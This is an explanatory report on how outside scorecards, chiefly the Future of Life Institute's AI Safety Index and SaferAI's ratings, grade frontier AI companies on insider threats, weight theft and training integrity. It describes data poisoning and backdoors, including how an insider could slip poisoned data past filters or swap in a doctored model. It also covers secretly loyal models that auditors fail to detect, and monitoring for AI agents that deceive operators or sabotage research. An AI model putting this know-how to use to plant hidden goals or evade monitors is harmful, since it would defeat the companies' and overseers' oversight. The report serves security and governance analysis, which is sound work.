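# How external scorecards grade frontier AI companies on insider threats and training integrity

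## Insider threats, training integrity and the organisations that grade them

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Since 2023, several outside groups have published scorecards comparing these companies on safety, based mostly on what the companies disclose about themselves. Two risks are hard for these groups to grade because both arise inside the company, where outsiders see least. The first is the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, steals, leaks or alters what they can reach. The second is a loss of training integrity, the assurance that only authorised people changed the data, code, settings and saved versions behind a model, and only for approved reasons. The two risks overlap, but outsiders can also corrupt training, and insiders can do serious damage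 without interfering with it.

### Theft and tampering

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The person exploits, or intends to exploit, the access an organisation has given them to something it values. The definition covers both an engineer with a grudge and an employee working for a foreign state. Insiders also tend to acquire more access than their role gives them, so a list of people with official access to a system understates its exposure.

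The most obvious thing to steal from a frontier AI company is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and without the company's usage limits or monitoring. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Know-how can also leak, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a short conversation can be enough to pass on a valuable training technique.

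An insider who tampers with a model changes what it does instead of stealing it. They might secretly add examples to the training data, alter the training code, or replace a saved model with a doctored copy. They might also change the reward settings, the rules that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and so determine which behaviour training strengthens. In information security, theft is an attack on confidentiality and tampering is an attack on integrity.

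*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides tampering by purpose into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. Subversion makes the model work for the attacker. Its simplest form is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking the same sensitive questions many times. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is working on government code.

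How an attacker can poison training data depends on whether they have inside access to the company. Much of the text for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, comes from the public web, so an outsider can poison it by publishing something and hoping the company collects it. Data for post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves, mostly comes from private sources. Poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can also read the company's data filters and create data that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data, but this is based on judgement rather than measurement.

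Backdooring a model can take very little poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the number needed did not rise with model size. At about 1,150 tokens each, those documents total roughly 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne then consider a larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would have to submit a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, but this would still be only 0.00029% of the training data. The estimate assumes that the result holds for models hundreds of times larger than those tested. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't know how the filter works, and an insider who does would need far less poisoned text.

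Some tampering is easy to catch. Weights set to zero are easy to see, and adding random noise to the weights makes the model's error jump suddenly compared with the company's records of earlier saved versions. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and swapping it in for the real one.

### Hidden loyalties

The most serious result of tampering is a hidden loyalty, which most of the literature calls a "secret loyalty". This is a goal secretly trained into a model so that it serves a particular person or group. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sets two conditions: someone must have deliberately caused the model to advance a specific actor's interests, and the people who operate, audit or use it must not have been told. An accidental bias fails the first condition, and an open instruction to favour the company fails the second. *AIs with Secret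 Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, treats such open instructions as a different problem because regulators, customers and the press can at least see them and object.

Loyalties vary in how often they are active and how much they let the model decide for itself. A narrow loyalty might make the model insert one particular flaw into a program when the prompt contains a password. With a broad one, the model might look for chances to help its beneficiary in every conversation and decide how to do it.

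*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger gave open-weight Qwen-2.5 models a narrow loyalty, training them to favour a beneficiary under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models, with a realistic amount of access, could not tell them from clean ones. Asking the models outright never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce broad loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of their time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone else, but that this could change soon.

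Writers differ over which attackers pose the greatest threat. Banerjee and Aarne put foreign states first and call insiders "moderately likely" attackers, but note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts company leaders alongside states, because senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training systems, can get around monitoring, and will be among the last whose jobs AI takes over. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a wider range of attackers, including company employees, foreign hackers and misaligned AI systems.

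Executives are hard for any security programme to guard against because they can often override its controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior researchers have less authority, but they handle data and training runs every day and attract less attention. The law may not deter either group much. According to Banerjee and Aarne, US espionage law clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but no court has tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access they were entitled to use.

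### Why a control against theft may not stop tampering

One of the stronger protections in RAND's work is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take nearly three years. But the limit would not stop an engineer who prepares training data from adding 250 poisoned documents to the next batch, which may give the next model a backdoor. The documents are a little over a megabyte of text, they travel towards the model rather than away from it, and the engineer has permission to put them there. Requiring a colleague to approve the batch might stop the attack, and a log of who added which documents would at least help to find the culprit later.

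Many measures help against both theft and tampering. Limiting who can reach the weights, for example, reduces the number of people who can copy or swap them. But some measures address only one of these threats, and a scorecard that awards points for "security" without specifying the threat will tend to reward protection from theft, because most of the written guidance is about theft.

### Nine controls

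Of the dozens of measures in the security literature, nine together cover both theft and tampering. They serve as a checklist for what a scorecard does and does not examine.

1. Staff vetting keeps some people with hostile intentions or compromising ties from getting access in the first place.
2. Minimal access to weights cuts the number of people who could copy or replace a model.
3. Two-person approval of changes to training code, data and settings prevents anyone from altering a training run alone.
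4. Tamper-evident logs show who changed what, and also show whether someone later edited the record.
5. Records of where data and saved models came from expose material with no legitimate source and models that differ from the approved version.
6. Monitoring of staff access detects odd behaviour, such as a bulk download or a visit to a dataset that has nothing to do with the person's job.
7. Tests of the finished model for hidden goals can detect tampering that got past every earlier control.
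8. Protected reporting channels bring out what colleagues have noticed, by shielding them from retaliation.
9. Independent security audits detect controls that exist on paper and fail in practice.

None of these measures is enough alone, and some, most clearly vetting, are weaker than they sound. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became threats after they joined, which a check at hiring cannot catch, though known cases may leave out the most careful infiltrators. Monitoring and reporting channels matter partly because people can change after they are hired.

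The protection that two-person approval offers depends on which actions require it. RAND lists multiparty authorisation among its protocols for sensitive operations involving model weights. Banerjee and Aarne want it for changing datasets, updating data filters and releasing new models. A company could truthfully report that it requires such approval for sensitive operations on weights, yet not require it for any of the actions Banerjee and Aarne list.

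A model's origin is harder to verify during training than afterwards. For a finished model, the company can fairly simply compute a digital fingerprint of the approved version and periodically compare it with the model that is running. During training, the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare against. Saving everything at each step (weights, data batch, settings, random seeds) would solve this in principle, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to overwhelm storage and call for research into less demanding methods. A scorecard can therefore fairly mark a company down for failing to sign its saved models, but not for lacking a complete training record.

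Tests for hidden goals face the difficulty that the Qwen experiment exposed. Examining a model's internal workings can find backdoors that questioning misses, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend running both sorts of test on every saved version, not just the last. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that a narrow loyalty with a simple trigger may leave little trace inside the model either. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goals, so companies have to rely more on controls that act earlier.

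Most of the listed safeguards are less effective when the suspect is an executive, because the people who run the vetting, logs and monitoring ultimately report to that person. Reporting channels and independent audits work better if their reports go to someone outside the chain of command. The research agenda recommends that companies hold executives to the same strict rules on access to training systems as everyone else.

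Many of these measures also slow researchers down, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market pressure alone will get companies to adopt them.

### The RAND security levels

RAND's scale of five levels, SL1 to SL5, is the nearest thing to a common measure of security at AI companies. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a company's protection of its model weights can withstand. RAND drew up the scale after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which give rough sizes for the attackers.

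| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
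| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. RAND says that SL2 does not cover insiders, and that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company's claim to meet SL2 therefore doesn't imply protection against its own staff. SL3 requires a formal insider-threat programme, continuous checks for unusual activity, and software that lets authorised staff use the weights without being able to copy them easily. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees. SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024, requires supervision of everyone's physical access to the weights.

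The experts agreed on much of SL1 and SL2 but less and less on the higher levels. On insider access, some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also cautions that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. An average score across many security measures can hide such a gap.

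The larger limit is that RAND wrote the scale for the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND lists 38 ways to attack and deliberately leaves out the poisoning of training data, because it considers this an unlikely step in stealing a model. It acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity matters but does not address how to do so. Several SL3 measures would also hinder someone tampering with a model, but nobody chose them for that purpose or assessed whether they are enough.

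The 2026 extension by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the five levels and applies them to training techniques and design know-how. It gives more detail on personnel measures, with whistleblower protection at the second level, screening of new hires and automated monitoring of staff behaviour at the third, and a two-person rule for access to the most sensitive knowledge at the fourth. It is still about secrecy, and its 44 methods of attack include data poisoning only as a way to make a model leak secrets.

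No comparable scale exists for integrity. A company at SL3 can use that level to describe its defences against theft by an employee, but it has no recognised way to describe its defences against an employee who alters the training data. Banerjee and Aarne criticise this gap and want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidance. General advice, such as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2025) recommendation to protect data from tampering while a model is being built, does not sort companies into levels that a grader could use.

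### Safety frameworks and the groups that grade them

A company's safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify and handle catastrophic risks from its models, makes up much of what graders read. Usually, the company names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. METR, a research group, helped originate the idea of these policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had one in December 2025. It lists nine elements that recur across the policies, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and internal or external oversight.

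Eleven of the twelve company policies METR reviewed cover the security of model weights, which METR describes as measures against access by unauthorised actors. That description leaves out insiders, who are by definition authorised. METR's nine common elements also do not include protection of the training process. Individual companies may promise more, but a grader who starts from the common elements will not be prompted to ask about tampering.

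Law has begun to shape these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for a framework that sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier, and who in the company is responsible. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that companies following the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and must meet four requirements on insider threats, starting with background checks on employees and contractors.

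Several groups use this material to produce grades. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the frameworks themselves. AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. Stanford researchers lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores disclosure. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House.

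| Scorecard | Who runs it | Began | Recent edition | What it grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with a panel of outside experts | December 2024 | Winter 2025 | Company safety practice as a whole, from risk assessment to governance |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | October 2024 | 2025 | Risk management as set out in published safety frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | April 2024 | 2025 | Company actions to prevent extreme risks, with security as one category |
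| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers led from Stanford | October 2023 | December 2025 | What companies disclose about their models and how they build them |
| White House commitments scorecard | Jennifer Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 2025 | Public evidence that companies kept their pledges |

None of the five focuses mainly on insider threats or training integrity. Where these topics count towards a grade, they account for a few indicators (individually scored items) in a much broader assessment.

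## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the five scorecards, covering subjects from chatbot benchmarks to lobbying and military contracts. The fourth edition appeared in July 2026 and grades nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

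### From evidence to grade

The institute's staff begin by gathering evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. They rely mainly on company publications, such as policies, research papers and documentation for new models, and add benchmark results and press reports. They stopped collecting evidence for this edition on 3 June 2026.

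The institute also sent each company a survey in April. Sixteen of its 34 questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest are about outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices. None covers how a company vets its staff, how many people can access the model weights, or who must approve a change to the training data. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous survey.

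The Future of Life Institute takes some of its evidence from other graders. For the Safety Frameworks domain, it uses SaferAI's indicators and some evidence that SaferAI supplied, but its own reviewers do the scoring. For an indicator on technical safety research, it starts from a list of publications that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch. His list runs to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it to the end of May 2026 and added five companies. The extended list has 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other companies. It includes studies of models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and tests for hidden goals depend on this kind of work. However, a count of papers doesn't show whether a company runs such tests on the models it sells.

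Staff compile this evidence into grading sheets that set out what each indicator covers and what each company has done. The sheets go to seven outside experts, all volunteers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise, and gives each company one letter per domain rather than grading each indicator. The institute sets no weights, so one reviewer may give the most weight to thresholds and another to oversight. A short scale describes what each letter means. In Safety Frameworks, for example, a C is for a basic framework that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail". None of the five descriptions for that domain mentions security.

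The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

### The Summer 2026 grades

The table gives the overall results and the three domains that have most to do with insiders and training.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability |
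|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The letters round down. xAI's 0.65 counts as an F because a D- starts at 0.7, and OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One sentence in the results gives OpenAI a C+ anyway.)

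The Future of Life Institute publishes a digest of the reviewers' comments, which suggests what drove the grades. On Safety Frameworks, the reviewers complained mostly about vague thresholds, weakened promises to pause development, and executives who can overrule their safety advisers. They praised Anthropic for detailed definitions and risk tiers. Only one of the digest's comments on this domain concerns security, and it credits Google DeepMind with a sound use of the RAND levels. Anthropic's B- is the best framework grade in the Index, but the comments barely address security, so the grade is little evidence that Anthropic guards its weights better than Google does.

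### Risk Treatment

The closest equivalent to a security grade is Risk Treatment, one of the four indicators in Safety Frameworks. Reviewers consider whether a company has containment measures, which control who can access the models; deployment safeguards, which prevent misuse and accidents once a model is in use; and assurance measures, which provide positive evidence that the model is safe. They also consider whether the company keeps monitoring its risks and safeguards over a model's life.

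Google DeepMind's entry has the most detail on containment. Its framework ties a RAND security level (SL) to each dangerous capability. It calls for SL2+ for models that could give serious help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's scale first addresses insiders at SL3, so Google's plan provides for them only when a model becomes useful for AI research, and not when it could help someone build a biological weapon. Google also adopts RAND's goals and principles without its list of concrete measures, so it is unclear whether SL3 at Google would include the formal insider-threat programme that RAND describes.

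The Future of Life Institute's entry on Anthropic summarises version 3.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a tier of safeguards it calls ASL-3 for models that could help produce known types of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The institute does not say which attackers ASL-3 should stop. The policy also sets out a standard for the whole industry, under which developers would have to argue convincingly that theft of their model weights would not make small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The institute notes that Anthropic's own commitments are less ambitious.

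OpenAI's entry is mainly about malicious users and misbehaving models. Its most relevant security promise is that outside auditors will regularly check its security controls once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold. The index lists this promise under a different indicator, Risk Governance. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not of whether the results were good. The institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under Risk Treatment, Meta's entry lists refusals, classifiers and monitoring for abuse, and xAI's lists safety training, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) and filters. These measures restrain customers and would do little to stop an engineer with access to the weights.

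Data poisoning comes up in the Risk Treatment sheet only for companies that have no framework of their own. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed a set of commitments published by a research institute under China's industry ministry, one of which is to "detect and promptly address data poisoning incidents" and to enforce access controls. The sheet includes the commitments "just for reference", and one reviewer dismissed them as generic. That criticism is fair, since signing a commitment is little evidence of a company's practice. Still, the entries for the five companies with frameworks contain no equivalent commitment about training data.

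Beside the company entries, the sheet reprints parts of the EU code of practice, including its requirement to address insider threats. The institute provides these passages as background and does not ask reviewers to grade companies against them.

### Monitoring inside the company

The Future of Life Institute designed the Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions indicator, in the Existential Safety domain, to address risks from a company's own AI models rather than its staff. Reviewers look for technical plans to catch models that deceive their operators, sabotage research or seek unauthorised access while employees are using them.

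Even so, this sheet contains the Index's most relevant passage on both insider threats and training integrity. Anthropic promises to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state once its models can automate research in key fields. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". The AI systems would also look for training processes or data that conflict with the constitution, Anthropic's public document on how its models should behave. This could catch an engineer who slipped poisoned examples into a training run, provided the engineer could not alter the logs and the AI searching them was trustworthy.

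This is only a goal, though, and Anthropic does not say that the system exists. Its policy also mentions stricter controls, including barriers between teams, restrictions against unauthorised changes to models, and usage rules that bind employees "up to and including the CEO". These would do more against a hidden loyalty planted by an executive, but they appear only among the recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not promised to adopt them itself. A reviewer who keeps to the indicator's definition would also have little reason to reward the part about human insiders.

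OpenAI described a system that monitors the AI coding agents its staff use. Another AI model reads each agent's full record of reasoning and actions, and raises an alert if the agent seems to depart from the user's intentions or break the company's security rules. An employee who told an agent to copy restricted files might trigger an alert, but one who copied them by hand would not. OpenAI's framework also lists recording agents' actions in a database that nobody can edit as an example of a possible safeguard.

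Z.ai told the institute that it logs everything employees type into its models and everything the models return, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and analyses them for abnormal activity. Google DeepMind and Meta described plans to assess the risks of internal use. The institute found no public plan from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

One survey option comes close to a control on staff access. Companies could tick a box to say that they give access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, only to employees with a research need and only for a limited time. Z.ai did not tick it, OpenAI referred to an earlier answer, and Anthropic replied that its approach was "nuanced" and depended on the product and the use.

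OpenAI also disclosed that its latest model was in broad use inside the company before outside testers finished their work on it. If someone had tampered with the model, it could have been writing code for OpenAI's staff before any outsider examined it.

The institute's survey also asked companies whether the model they released was the same version that went through the final safety tests. The institute does not present this as a question about training integrity, but a change between testing and release is an opportunity for tampering, because nobody may test the model again. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered that they released the same version. Google DeepMind said that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and did not mention them in the summary it published for that model. The answer printed for OpenAI is word for word the same as Google's, including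 the reference to 3.1 Pro, so it is probably a copying error. The question deals with changes that the company approved, and a company that did not know its model had been swapped would truthfully answer that nothing had changed.

In the Existential Safety domain, under Existential Safety Strategy, the institute also expects companies to have protocols that would stop insiders from using superintelligent systems to seize political power. This requirement is close to the concern about hidden loyalties, and it applies equally to executives and other insiders. However, it is one item in a long list that also covers alignment research and mass unemployment, and none of the company entries describes such a protocol.

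The Index also records actual cases of tampering, under an indicator about transparency. Twice in 2025, someone made unauthorised changes to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and xAI responded by publishing its prompts. Reviewers therefore read about the incidents as the reason for a disclosure that counts in xAI's favour, in a domain unrelated to security.

### Whistleblowing

Three of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability concern whistleblowing, making it the control on insiders that the Index examines most closely. They cover whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

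The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind described its policy in the survey. Meta makes its policy available to staff and said it was still developing a way to report breaches of its AI safety framework. Mistral says it has a policy and an anonymous reporting channel. DeepSeek and Z.ai have published nothing that the institute could find.

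The institute's staff judge quality by scoring each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. They take the criteria mostly from international standards and group them under five headings. A company gets zero on any criterion for which there is no information. The table shows the four companies with substantial scores.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
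| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0, based on its answers to the previous survey. Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. Some of the arithmetic is loose. Google DeepMind has full marks on all four AI-specific points, for instance, but an average of 9.

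A few of the 29 points matter most for insider threats. All four companies in the table get full marks for protecting staff who report poor cybersecurity, so an engineer who notices that too many colleagues can copy the weights should be able to say so safely. All nine companies get zero on two other points, which require an outside body to certify that the reporting system works and the company to check that nobody retaliates against a whistleblower in the year after an investigation.

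The institute also grades companies on whether they have a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, who are the hardest insiders for a company to police. OpenAI and Google DeepMind score 10, and Anthropic and Meta score zero. Anthropic's zero is odd because the institute notes in the same report that complaints about the executive in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy go to at least one member of the board.

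The scores depend heavily on what companies say about themselves, though the institute's staff do not always accept their answers as given. When asked whether it protects employees who take concerns to outsiders such as regulators or journalists, OpenAI chose the strongest option but added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to law-enforcement and regulatory agencies, which is a narrower promise. The institute gave it 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media. Meta got 10 for protecting reports about breaches of its safety framework, although its procedure for handling those reports was still in development.

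The written policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are almost equally good, and Meta's are not far behind, but the four companies' Governance grades range from B to D+. Part of the gap comes from the domain's fourth indicator, which covers company structure. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, while the other two are ordinary businesses. The companies' track records explain more of the gap. The reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies. They criticized Meta most, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

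Most of the cases in the track-record sheet have little to do with AI security. They include a manager's sexual misconduct, protests over military contracts and a dispute about an erotica feature. They are still relevant, because an employee who has watched a colleague lose a job over one kind of complaint may keep quiet about another. But they don't show whether anyone has reported a theft of weights or a suspicious training run, or what happened next.

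The indicator also treats leaks as a sign of problems with a company's culture rather than its security. In July 2025, someone inside xAI gave Business Insider internal documents about a project that recorded employees' faces to train Grok. The institute describes this as partly whistleblowing and as a sign of unease among staff. Its notes on best practice say that a healthy company should have few public leaks because it deals with problems internally. A leak can therefore lower a company's grade, but the Index has no place to record it as a failure of access control.

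### How much these indicators can move a grade

Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. If indicators counted equally within each domain, Risk Treatment, one of four indicators in Safety Frameworks, would make up 1/24 of the total, or about 4%. Internal Monitoring would make up the same share, and the three whistleblowing indicators would together make up 1/8, or 12.5%.

Only part of Risk Treatment concerns access to models. If its three kinds of measure also counted equally, containment would make up 1/72 of the overall score, or about 1.4%. Participation in the institute's survey, one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, would make up slightly more, at 1/60, or about 1.7%.

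A company that went from an F to an A on Risk Treatment would gain about 0.17 points overall, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Going from nothing to excellent on containment alone would add less than 0.06 points. The same improvement on all three whistleblowing indicators would add half a point.

These figures are only an illustration, because reviewers choose their own weights. Risk Treatment could account for anywhere from none of the overall score, if every Safety Frameworks reviewer ignored it, to a sixth, if they all based their grades on it alone. Outsiders can't work out the true figure while the individual grades stay confidential.

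### What the institute cannot assess

The Future of Life Institute states that it cannot assess "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. Those assessments don't show how well a company protects its weights. A company might carefully test whether its model can break into a bank and still let hundreds of employees copy the weights.

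The institute explains that it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. Where companies disclose little, it can't tell a badly protected company from a secretive one. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, since a full description of their defences would help an attacker.

This reasoning justifies leaving out a grade for spending on security, but it does not explain why the survey has no questions about security. The institute wrote the survey to fill gaps in public disclosure, and it got detailed answers about whistleblowing, even from companies that keep their policies private. It could also ask whether a company has a formal insider-threat programme, or whether changes to training data need a second person's approval, and a yes or no would reveal little. OpenAI used the box for extra comments to mention a bug bounty,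 a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and a grant programme for security research, all of which enlist outsiders to find weaknesses.

The institute also admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. In the survey, for example, Google DeepMind said that every safeguard its framework currently requires is fully in operation. Anthropic and Meta said that theirs were mostly in place, and OpenAI said that implementation was in progress. OpenAI may be behind the others, or it may have applied a stricter test to itself. The institute cannot tell which, because all four answers are self-reported and it has no access to the companies' systems.

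Successive editions have not closed the gap. Of the 37 indicators, 35 come from the Winter 2025 edition and two are new. The new ones cover companies' responses to major safety incidents and the military use of AI, not the protection of weights or training.

Critics of the Index have focused on other matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That may help explain the low grades in Existential Safety, but it matters less for indicators where the reviewers had so little evidence about security.

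Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights for anyone to download. The objection is reasonable for theft, since nobody needs to steal public weights and containment therefore matters mainly before release. But tampering still matters, because a backdoor in an open model would spread to everyone who downloads it, and the company could not recall the copies. DeepSeek, which failed overall, publishes some saved versions of its models from partway through training, which outsiders could use to trace when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. The Index mentions these versions under support for external research.

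## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI looks at much less evidence than the AI Safety Index but scores it in much finer detail. It grades only each company's published safety framework and gives the score, weight and reasoning for every item. Readers can use these to recalculate a company's grade and see exactly how much security contributes to it, which they can't do with the Index.

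SaferAI issued its first ratings in October 2024 and a second round in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that month that even companies known for promoting safety had done badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method and the full results for twelve companies.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

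SaferAI rates twelve companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks and then did so. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and the Emirati AI company G42. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), made the same promise but did not keep it. SaferAI leaves them out instead of giving them zero, so a company that publishes a vague framework can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

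SaferAI took its 65 criteria from an earlier paper by some of the same authors, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which warning signs should trigger which protections. Risk treatment covers the protections, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

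SaferAI gives each criterion one of seven scores. A framework that leaves the subject out gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement gets 10%, and limited information gets 25%. A structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and substantial detail with minor gaps gets 75%. Excellent treatment gets 90%, and exemplary treatment gets 100%. SaferAI then combines the scores using weights that reflect its own judgement of what matters most.

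SaferAI gives a company more credit for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it. xAI lost points this way in 2025. It promised outside testing of its safeguards in its February draft, but in the August version it said only that it may give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications.

One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores, and the written justifications run to more than 100,000 words.

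The results are low across the board. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that a young industry will fall short of practices that others developed over decades. But they also calculate that a company which copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%. (The abstract gives 51%, apparently because of an inconsistent figure for one of the four groups.)

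### Working out the containment score

SaferAI grades containment measures, the security controls on access to model weights and infrastructure, under risk treatment. Usually, 60% of the score depends on how precisely the company defines the measures for each level of danger, and 40% on proof that they are sufficient. SaferAI wants this proof before the company has a model dangerous enough to need the measures.

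Amazon got 90% for definition and 50% for proof, while Anthropic got 50% and 25%:

- Amazon: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%
- Anthropic: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

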